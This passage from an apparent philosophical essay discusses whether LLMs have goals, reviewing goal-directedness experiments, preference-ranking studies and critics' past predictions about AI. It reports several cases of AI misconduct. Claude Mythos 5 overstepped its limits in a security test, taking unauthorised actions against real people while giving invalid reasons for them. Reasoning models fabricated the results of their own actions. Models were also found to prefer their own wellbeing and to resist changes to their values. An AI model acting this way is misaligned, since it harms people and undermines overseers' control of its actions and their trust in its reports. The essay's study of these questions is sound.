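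Cappelen and Dever reply that ChatGPT wants to answer questions, so deleting it or training it on false information would make its "life" go less well. This assumes that thwarting any goal harms the system that has it. An open window can keep a thermostat from reaching its set temperature, but nobody thinks this harms the thermostat. There must be some further difference between ChatGPT and a thermostat, and the disagreement is about what it is.

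#### Playing a character

Murray Shanahan, a cognitive roboticist, and his colleagues set out another view in 2023, that an LLM only plays a character who has goals. A pretrained network can continue a text in the voice of a pirate or a physicist, and post-training makes it favour the role of a helpful assistant. If the assistant says it doesn't want to be switched off, the network may only be producing what a character in its position would say in a story, just as an actor playing Macbeth can say he wants the crown without wanting it himself.

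Shanahan's group used the game of twenty questions as an example. A person thinks of an object at the start and sticks to it, but a chatbot may not have settled on one, even after replying that it has. If someone regenerates its final answer several times, it may name a different object each time, each consistent with its earlier replies.

The comparison with actors explains why a short prompt can change the goals a model seems to have. Role-play can still do harm, because an agent that plays a thief and has access to a bank account can really take the money. An actor playing Macbeth also has goals of his own, while an LLM may have none behind its role. If so, we can say that the goals belong to the character or that there are none, but in both cases we need to know how stable the apparent goals are. A role that post-training has made hard to drop is, in effect, a learned tendency.

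Every attempt to attribute wants to an LLM faces the problem that its answers can change when a question is reworded. Someone who wants to go to Vienna still wants to go when a friend asks about it in different words. Millière and Buckner treat this sensitivity to wording as evidence against stable beliefs in LLMs, and it is equally evidence against stable desires. Researchers have therefore tried to measure how firmly LLMs pursue goals and how consistent their preferences are.

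### How hard does a model try?

A system that fails at a task may lack the skill or may not be using it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and abilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

GD = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*ₘₐₓ − *R*₀)

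*R* is the model's average result, *R*₀ is what random choices would achieve, and *R*ₘₐₓ is what the model could achieve if it used its abilities fully. The score is 1 if the model did as well as its abilities allow, even if those abilities are poor, and 0 if it did only as well as random choices would.

In one task, a model had three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error of about 10 per cent of the block's height. Averaging four measurements halves the typical error, so a model that is trying hard should measure several times. To find *R*ₘₐₓ, the researchers separately had each model estimate one block's height, then used its errors to simulate how well it could choose blocks.

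Suppose a tower of two randomly chosen blocks is 15 centimetres tall on average. Given its skill at measuring blocks, the model could build a tower of 16.8 centimetres, but it builds one of 16.2. Its goal-directedness is the share of the possible improvement over random choice that it achieves, which is (16.2 − 15)/(16.8 − 15), or about 0.67.

Other tasks required dividing blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In some of these, one action in five failed at random, and the software sometimes interrupted with a passage from Wikipedia. Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task and subtask with each number of blocks. Most did not fully use their abilities. Every model measured less carefully when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that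 it should probably take more measurements, but did not take them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the tasks, which suggests that the score measures something stable about a model. The score also differed from raw success. GPT-4o was excellent at building a specified arrangement of blocks but used that skill less well when it also had to plan the arrangement. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it did not come close to its full ability.

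A model may score low because its developers trained it to keep its answers short and finish quickly, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. The test would then measure the model's neglect of its assigned task, but not the learned tendency that caused it. The models tested also date from early 2025 or before. The researchers tried models that reason at length, but these often made up the results of their own actions.

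#### The useless key

A later experiment shows both an assigned task and something like a learned tendency. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, navigate to a goal square on a grid. The model could see the whole grid and moved one square at a time. Mirroring or rotating the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, didn't significantly change its performance, so it wasn't relying on habits such as "go right".

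When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. With the door removed, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wasted moves went towards it. In another layout, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one, the model picked up the key 67 per cent of the time. Its success rate there was 71.4 per cent, compared with 75.5 per cent on the same grid without a key, though a difference that small could be due to chance.

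The model probably learned to value keys because they matter in most games people write about. Nobody assigned it this tendency. In the layout without the door, the model usually left the key alone and reached the goal in about 99 per cent of runs, so the assigned task outweighed the habit there. The habit had more influence where the key lay on one of two equally short routes, since collecting it took no extra moves.

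Arghal and colleagues also looked inside the network. Their probes recovered a rough map with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and plans several moves long. The model's moves were mostly consistent with this information. After the model reasoned in writing, the internal information was less about the layout and more about the next move. The probes that recovered the map were non-linear, so, as with the first probes of Othello-GPT, they may have computed some of the map themselves instead of reading it from the network. Still, a map, a target and a plan are much of what we would expect to find in a system pursuing a goal.

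### Do models have preferences of their own?

In the block and grid experiments, the researchers supplied the goal. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for preferences that nobody had supplied. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as a reply.

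The researchers then tested whether a single ranking could explain each model's choices. They gave every outcome an average value μ and a spread σ, and modelled the chance of choosing *x* over *y* as

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If *x* is worth one unit more than *y* and both have a spread of 0.5, a model should choose *x* about 92 per cent of the time.

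Larger models fitted this pattern better. One sign of inconsistency is a cycle, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. If a model chose by tossing coins, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form cycles, but fewer than 1 per cent did in the largest models. The models' preferences also predicted their answers to open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option they had ranked highest more than 60 per cent of the time.

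Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that one life in Japan was worth about ten in the United States, and that its own wellbeing mattered more than that of a middle-class American. Larger models' choices were also less favorable to future changes in their preferences. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in LLMs in a meaningful sense.

The researchers asked each question with the two outcomes in both orders and combined the answers, which hides one kind of instability. A model that always picks option A appears indifferent between the outcomes, when its choice depends on their order, which should be irrelevant. The consistent ranking is therefore a pattern in averages, and a single answer may not follow it.

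#### Offering a model what it prefers

Consistent choices might still have no influence on anything else a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first repeated the earlier result, in which a fitted ranking predicted 94 per cent of the choices that hadn't been used to fit it. Then they had the models write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translate from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. There were two versions of each prompt, one with an outcome the model had ranked high and one with an outcome it had ranked low. Three LLM judges compared the two pieces of work without knowing which version had produced each.

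If the models cared about the outcomes, they should have done better work for the ones they preferred, but none did in any task. The researchers made other comparisons to check that the quality of the work could change.

| First version of the prompt | Second version | How often the first produced the better work |
|---|---|---|
| Success brings an outcome the model ranks high | Success brings an outcome it ranks low | 51.2% |
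| Urges the model to make an effort | Doesn't | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" at the task | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Success funds something harmful | Mentions no sponsor | 40.5% |

A score of 50 per cent means no difference. The models' own ranking had no effect. They had not already reached their limit, since they could evidently do better work when told to. They also responded when the promised consequences were harmful, so they hadn't simply ignored that part of the prompt.

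This is a serious problem for the claim that the rankings are goals. A person who says that saving the whales matters enormously, but works no harder for the whales than for a cause they dislike, has an opinion but not much of a motive. But Zhou and Ackerman don't show that LLMs have no motives. The drop in quality for harmful causes looks like a real learned tendency, and an experiment by Slama and colleagues, which Zhou and Ackerman describe, found that models' preferences predicted which donations they recommended and which requests they refused. Preferences seem to matter when the model is deciding on the outcome itself, and much less when the outcome is a reward for doing something else.

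Two other studies suggest that we should trust what models do more than what they report. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) had LLMs choose actions with uncertain results and inferred their preferences from the choices. These inferred preferences described later actions substantially better than the preferences the models stated. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked LLMs how much another person would pay for various things. If someone would pay 30 dollars for a lamp and 20 for a clock, they should be willing to pay 10 to exchange the clock for the lamp. The models' figures weren't consistent in this way. The figures concern other people's preferences, not the model's own, but they show that a model can be consistent when it picks A or B and inconsistent when it has to name a number.

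### Do long tasks require wanting?

In 2023 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, argued that the ability to do long tasks goes together with wanting things "in the behaviorist sense". A system wants an outcome in this sense if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacles, whether or not it feels anything.

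Soares argues that in a task that takes months, things go wrong that nobody foresaw, so no fixed list of steps will be enough. To succeed regularly, a system has to notice each problem and find another way to the same result. Developers who train systems to succeed at such tasks are therefore also training them to keep returning to a target, which is what he means by wanting.

A long task doesn't by itself require a system to want anything in this sense. A factory robot can weld car doors for ten years without wanting anything, because its surroundings never change and it stops if a door is missing. But the argument fits open-ended work well. An agent that spends a day on a program meets dozens of errors that its user never mentioned and keeps working towards the feature the user asked for. Researchers could test Soares's claim by checking whether agents good at long tasks score higher on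 measures like that of Everitt and colleagues than the models of early 2025 did.

We can't infer from the claim which outcome a system will want. A good taxi driver gets round closed roads and traffic jams to reach the airport, then takes the next passenger somewhere else with equal determination. An LLM agent could similarly want each assigned outcome strongly, in Soares's sense, and want nothing between tasks. Soares also warns that training may produce a system that pursues a different target from the one its developers intended. That is possible, because a training objective doesn't determine which tendency a system learns, but it needs an argument separate from the one about obstacles.

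An agent can cause trouble without any goal of its own if it pursues its assigned task too single-mindedly. In a July 2026 security test at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions against real people outside the test in order to complete the challenge, though no harm resulted. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often gave invalid reasons for believing that the people were simulated, and it often acted against them even where it answered, when asked directly, that this would harm real people.

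This is good evidence that a model can pursue a task beyond the limits people meant to set, and that its stated view of harm doesn't always control its actions. It isn't evidence that the model had a goal of its own, because the actions served the testers' challenge. To show such a goal, the model would have to work towards the same outcome in many unrelated tasks, without anyone asking for it, and continue when its users told it to stop. Even then, someone who shares Butlin and Viebahn's view could call this a persistent learned tendency, because the model would be no worse off if it failed.

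## Does the fall of one barrier predict the fall of the next?

People who expect machines to gain general intelligence, agency and goals often point out that critics were wrong about language. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Critics said that machines could not do X without Y. For example, machines could not use language without a body.
2. Machines now do X without Y.
3. So critics' claims about what machines can't do are poor guides.
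4. Critics now make similar claims about general intelligence, agency and goals.
5. So these barriers will probably fall too.

People usually hint at this argument rather than state it in full. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, comes closest to stating it. In February 2026 he told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that since 2017 he had thought progress depends on a few things, mainly computing power, plenty of varied data, long training and an objective that keeps working at scale. He thinks claims that "we need a new method to do something" don't matter very much. But he bases his forecasts on the success of these methods, not on the failures of critics, and he added that he didn't believe AI was "basically at AGI".

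The step from 2 to 3 is too quick. A friend who was wrong about the weather may still be right about the bus timetable, because the two opinions have different grounds. A more careful version of the argument looks at the critic's reason:

1. A critic gave a reason, R, why machines without Y could not do X.
2. Machines without Y do X.
3. So R is false, or it doesn't apply to these machines.
4. The critic's case that machines without Y can't do Z also depends on R.
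5. So that case fails.

This inference is valid, but it only removes one argument against Z and gives no reason to expect Z. To expect Z, we would need something like Amodei's claim that the methods that produced X are already working on Z.

### What Dreyfus predicted

*What Computers Still Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1992) reissues a 1972 book with a long new introduction. The 1972 text sorts intelligent activities into four areas. Computers could handle the first two, rote association and simple formal tasks such as noughts and crosses. The third, which included chess and go, was "only partially programmable". The fourth, which included riddles and natural language, was "totally intractable", and his table of the kinds of program suited to each area lists "None" for it. Dreyfus thought that computers were near the limit of what they could do, and that a machine able to use a natural language "would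 have to have a body".

Dreyfus's reason was that any fact can matter in some situation. People see which facts matter because they have bodies, needs and a human upbringing, whereas a programmer would have to spell all this out. *Lecture by Professor Hubert Dreyfus Presented at UH 1/27/98* (Dreyfus, 1998) illustrates the problem with a story about a birthday. Janet wants to give Jack a kite, but Jack already has one and will make her take it back. By the usual grammatical rule, "it" should be the last kite mentioned, the one Jack already has. Any four-year-old knows that "it" is the new kite, and the difficulty is how a computer would know this.

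LLMs now resolve pronouns like this one without having bodies, so Dreyfus's reason fails for the functional understanding of language. But nobody has achieved that understanding by writing down facts and rules, as he predicted.

### Pinker and Aaronson

In June 2022 the psychologist Steven Pinker debated the future of LLMs with Aaronson (2022) in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*. Pinker doubted that larger models would stop making the silly mistakes that Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis had been collecting from GPT-3. He thought enormous training sets could at best compensate for the lack of a world model. He also said that people use language to express and perceive intentions, which GPT-3 had no way to represent, and that this was why "no one is using GPT-3 to answer their email". Yet he admitted that such networks had refuted his own intuitions about what they could do.

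ChatGPT appeared five months later, and people now routinely use LLMs for email. Pinker's remark described 2022 and wasn't a forecast, but his explanation implied that someone would first have to work out how to represent intentions. Post-training made the models good at working out what users want without anyone having solved that problem.

Aaronson replied that the decade would show whether LLMs could reject absurd premises, avoid contradicting themselves, and perhaps even produce original proofs. The question about proofs was answered in 2026, but it is less clear whether LLMs can reject absurd premises, because the best models still sometimes accept a false assumption in a question.

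Pinker also thought that "general intelligence" was a meaningless idea. He argued that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, so we should expect better and better gadgets, each for its own job. That prediction is hard to reconcile with the fact that the same LLM can now write programs, prove theorems and learn unfamiliar games. He also held that a goal has to be built into a system from outside, which still fits the evidence if training counts as building it in.

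Aaronson, too, had "utterly failed to predict the deep learning revolution", as he admitted in a comment quoted in *No one had predicted GPT-3. How do you update your priors?* (2022). He had thought it stupid to expect human-level AI to emerge once computers were fast enough, because researchers might need centuries to learn how to use that speed.

### The record

Optimistic predictions about AI have failed too. The philosopher Brey (2001) recalls that Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, two founders of AI, made forecasts in the 1960s that soon looked foolish. Minsky predicted that AI would reach all its important goals within a generation, but by 1982 he was telling a reporter that AI was one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on.

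| Prediction | What they thought it would take | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1965, Simon: computers will do any human task by 1985 | Digital computers and formal logic | Wrong |
| 1972, Dreyfus: explicit rules will not capture common sense | A body, needs and a human upbringing | Still holds |
| 1972, Dreyfus: digital computers will not master natural language | The same, and probably a non-digital machine | Held for nearly 50 years, then failed |
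| 1980s, Dreyfus: Japan's ten-year project to build intelligent machines will fail | Intuition from long experience | Right: the government closed the project in 1992 |
| 1992, Dreyfus: brain-inspired AI is unlikely to make substantial progress in the foreseeable future | A device with human concerns and a human structure | Held for about 20 years, then failed |
| 2022, Pinker: larger models will probably go on making silly blunders | A world model | Mostly wrong, though some blunders remain and developers changed more than size |
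| 2023, Amodei: in three years, an hour's chat with an AI will be hard to tell from one with an educated person | More computing power, data and training | Right, according to Patel |
| 2023, Patel: such an AI could automate large parts of white-collar work | Conversation at that level | Wrong as of February 2026 |

The last row directly tests the inference. Patel expected that once machines could talk like an educated person, they would go on to do much office work. He told Amodei that machines could now talk that way but weren't doing much of the work.

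Something similar happened around 1970. Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU could follow typed English commands to move simulated blocks, and many researchers thought they only had to extend such miniature worlds to get real intelligence. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Dreyfus objected that the blocks cut language off from its human context and turned conversation into "a manageable game". He pointed to Eugene Charniak's failed attempt to write a program that could understand children's stories.

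A method's ability to extend to new tasks is a better guide to whether the next barrier will fall than a critic's error about the last one. SHRDLU's success didn't extend to other subjects because its rules were about blocks, and a programmer who wanted it to discuss birthdays had to write new ones. The training methods behind LLMs have worked for programs, proofs and games as well as text.

### Do we only remember the failures?

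A claim that machines will never do something is disproved if a machine does it, but it can't be confirmed, because a machine might still do it later. Suppose critics name 20 things that machines will never do, and machines manage five of them. Counting only the settled cases, the critics were wrong five times out of five, even if they are right about the other 15.

In the comments on *AI prediction case study 2*, one reader calls Dreyfus a "stopped clock" because his answer was always no, but concedes that a naysayer can hardly make interesting, testable predictions without progress overtaking them. Dreyfus thought that chess programs were bound to run into difficulties, but that how far they could go was an empirical question. Another reader remembers him as saying that chess was fundamentally too hard for a computer. He was too pessimistic, but less so than people remember.

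Forecasts with dates are a fairer test, because either side can turn out to be right. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart correctly predicted the failure of Japan's project, which *Newsweek* had presented as a race to build machines that could "very nearly think". *AI prediction case study 2* concludes that Dreyfus was often right, and "right for the right reasons", especially about the trouble computers would have with ambiguity. It says he went wrong mostly by pushing his predictions to extremes.

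Dreyfus also used the inference in reverse. In 1972 he cited AI's predictions and results as evidence that it was on the wrong track. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books questioned how significant "this now aging material" was. That was a good question, because the failures of rule-based programs were weak evidence about programs that nobody had yet thought of. People who now cite the failures of critics should ask the same question about their own evidence.

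So premise 3 is too broad, and counting failed predictions can't fix that. The more careful version of the argument still stands, because it depends on whether a particular reason was wrong, not on how often critics are wrong.

### Were the critics right about rules?

Since Dreyfus was mainly attacking rule-based programs, a defender could say that the success of LLMs proves him right. In 1992 he welcomed neural networks as evidence that a system could respond sensibly to a situation without a theory of it. In 1972 he had already quoted Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who thought translation might need a new type of computer. It would work with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities", which is a fair description of what happens inside an LLM.

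Dreyfus compared AI researchers to alchemists. People did eventually turn lead into gold, but only after they replaced alchemy with nuclear physics. On this view, LLMs are a similar change of method, and critics who saw that the old methods would fail are worth listening to about the limits of the new ones.

The defence only partly excuses him. LLMs run on ordinary digital computers, whereas his long-run hopes were for non-digital machines. He also considered neural networks directly in 1992 and suspected the approach was "merely getting its deserved chance to fail".

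Dreyfus supported this with a story about a network that the US army trained to spot tanks in a forest. It did well even on photographs it had never seen, but failed completely when the researchers took a new set. The original pictures with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and the ones without on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to recognise shadows. (Nobody seems to have traced the story to a documented experiment, but networks do make mistakes of this kind.) He concluded that a network would have to share our common sense, and perhaps the size and structure of our brains, before it could generalise as we do.

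LLMs have shown that machines can learn much of that common sense from what people write. They still take shortcuts, but they generalise far better than his argument allowed. His argument about hand-written rules has held up, but his claim that a machine needs a human body and a human life has failed, at least for language. A critic who says that machines need these for general intelligence now has to give a different reason.

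### Language left a record

GPT-3 trained on about half a trillion words, which Pinker estimated to be roughly 10,000 years of continuous speech. There is no comparable archive of people trying things, seeing what happens and trying again. If LLMs succeeded because they had so much text to train on, they may do much worse where no comparable archive exists.

Amodei's account of how the models improved gives this objection some support. He recalls that GPT-1, which was trained mostly on fiction, didn't generalise well to other kinds of text, and that generalisation came when GPT-2 was trained on a wide sample of the web. He expects training by reward to follow the same path, from mathematics contests to programming and then to many other tasks. Patel replied that programming may be a special case, because a program's files contain much of what a new worker has to learn. His video editors,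 by contrast, spend months learning his taste and what his audience likes, and almost none of that is written down.

Machines can also create a record by acting. Dreyfus's 1992 introduction describes a backgammon program that reached the level of a good tournament player by playing hundreds of thousands of games against itself. He called this a small step in the right direction, but objected that someone has to write a rule for scoring each result. Backgammon comes with such a rule, but there is none for comforting a friend or running a meeting. Sutton's preferred remedy for LLMs, learning from reward, faces the same difficulty.

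Amodei's remaining doubts are similar. He is very confident about tasks that someone can check, and slightly less confident about tasks that are harder to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He also says skills are already carrying over from the first kind of task to the second. If he is right, the missing record is a barrier in practice, and Epoch's tests on research work suggest it was still considerable in November 2026.

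The record of language was never complete either. Birhane and McGann deny that a natural language is a finished thing that an LLM could capture in full. If they are right, an incomplete record was enough for machines to use language very well, and an incomplete record of action might be enough for them to act competently in many cases.

Wanting is a harder case. Models have plenty of text about what people want, but they may learn from it only how people talk about wanting. In the experiment where models worked no harder for outcomes they had ranked high, the rankings seem to have been this kind of talk. Rewards can train a system to pursue an outcome persistently, but more data won't settle whether that counts as wanting.

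### Barriers that no test can remove

Neither Searle's argument nor the view that only a self-maintaining system can be an agent depends on how well machines perform. If these describe barriers in principle, the barriers didn't fall when machines learned to use language, and the inference from the fall of one barrier to the fall of the next doesn't apply to them.

Such barriers don't rule out any performance either, though people often forget this. The philosopher Pete Wolfendale, quoted in Belshaw's *LLMs are "in the game, even if they're not strictly playing it"*, observes that words like "consciousness" and "meaning" often stand in for other ideas. Someone who says that machines can't be conscious may be predicting, "without addressing the underlying capacities", that they will never reach a certain level of intelligence or agency. An agent without intent could still book the train, even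 if Tech Policy Press' *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* is right that fluent language gives only an illusion of intent.

Some claims mix the two kinds of barrier. Dreyfus called the human way of being in a situation "unprogrammable in principle using presently conceivable techniques". "In principle" makes the barrier sound permanent, but the rest of the phrase limits the claim to techniques that were conceivable when he wrote it.

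The careful version of the inference therefore gives different results for the three remaining targets. It most weakens the arguments that machines can't be generally intelligent, because many of them relied on the same reasons as the arguments that machines can't understand language, such as the need for a body or for explicit rules. It doesn't affect strict accounts of agency or the claim that nothing is good or bad for an LLM, because neither depends on what an LLM can say. AI agents already have agency and goals in the weaker senses, and their behavior is the evidence for this, so no inference from language is needed.

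### When is it fair to move the goalposts?

Critics are sometimes right to reject a test after a machine has passed it, even though others often accuse them of moving the goalposts. The army's researchers were right to make their test harder by taking new photographs after the network had passed. The people who gave up on Winograd schemas also had good reason, because they could show that some of the sentences gave the answer away.

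A new test corrects a bad one if it meets three conditions:

- Someone can show how a system could pass the old test without the ability, and the evidence for this isn't just that a machine passed.
- The new test closes that gap, and people who have the ability still pass.
- The critic says in advance what result would count as success.

Critics are evading the result if they replace a test whose only fault is that a machine passed it. Dreyfus borrowed a similar standard from the philosopher Imre Lakatos when he called rule-based AI a degenerating research programme, one that starts with impressive results and then keeps running into problems its methods can't handle. A line of criticism can also degenerate if all it does is explain away the latest success.

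Marcus and Davis drew up lists of blunders for one model after another. Pinker defended the lists as scientific probes of whether human language works the way GPT-3 does, and for that question the defence is good. No single test was meant to settle it, and he had other evidence, such as that a half-trained GPT doesn't sound like a toddler. But as a test of whether larger models will overcome their blunders, a fresh list after each release fails the third condition, because there can always be another list. Marcus did better when he and the blogger Scott Alexander made concrete bets about what AI would be able to do by 2030, which either of them could lose.

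Optimists also change how they define progress. Scaling laws originally described how a model's prediction error falls as developers add computing power and data. In an essay that Lockwood quotes, Amodei writes that behind all the talk of AI hitting a wall there has been "a smooth, unyielding increase in AI's cognitive capabilities". Lockwood comments that this reinterprets the scaling laws, much as people have reinterpreted Moore's law (a rule of thumb about the growth of computing power) so that it would still hold.

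Amodei has some evidence for the wider claim, since he reports that scores on many tasks also rise steadily with the amount of training by reward. But Patel pointed out that nobody had published a scaling law for that kind of training. The essay also describes the trend as smooth behind the volatility without saying how long a stall would have to last to count against it, so almost any bad year could be put down to volatility. Amodei's forecast to Patel is a fairer test. He gave a 90 per cent chance that there would be a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and said that if it existed, everyone in Washington would know.
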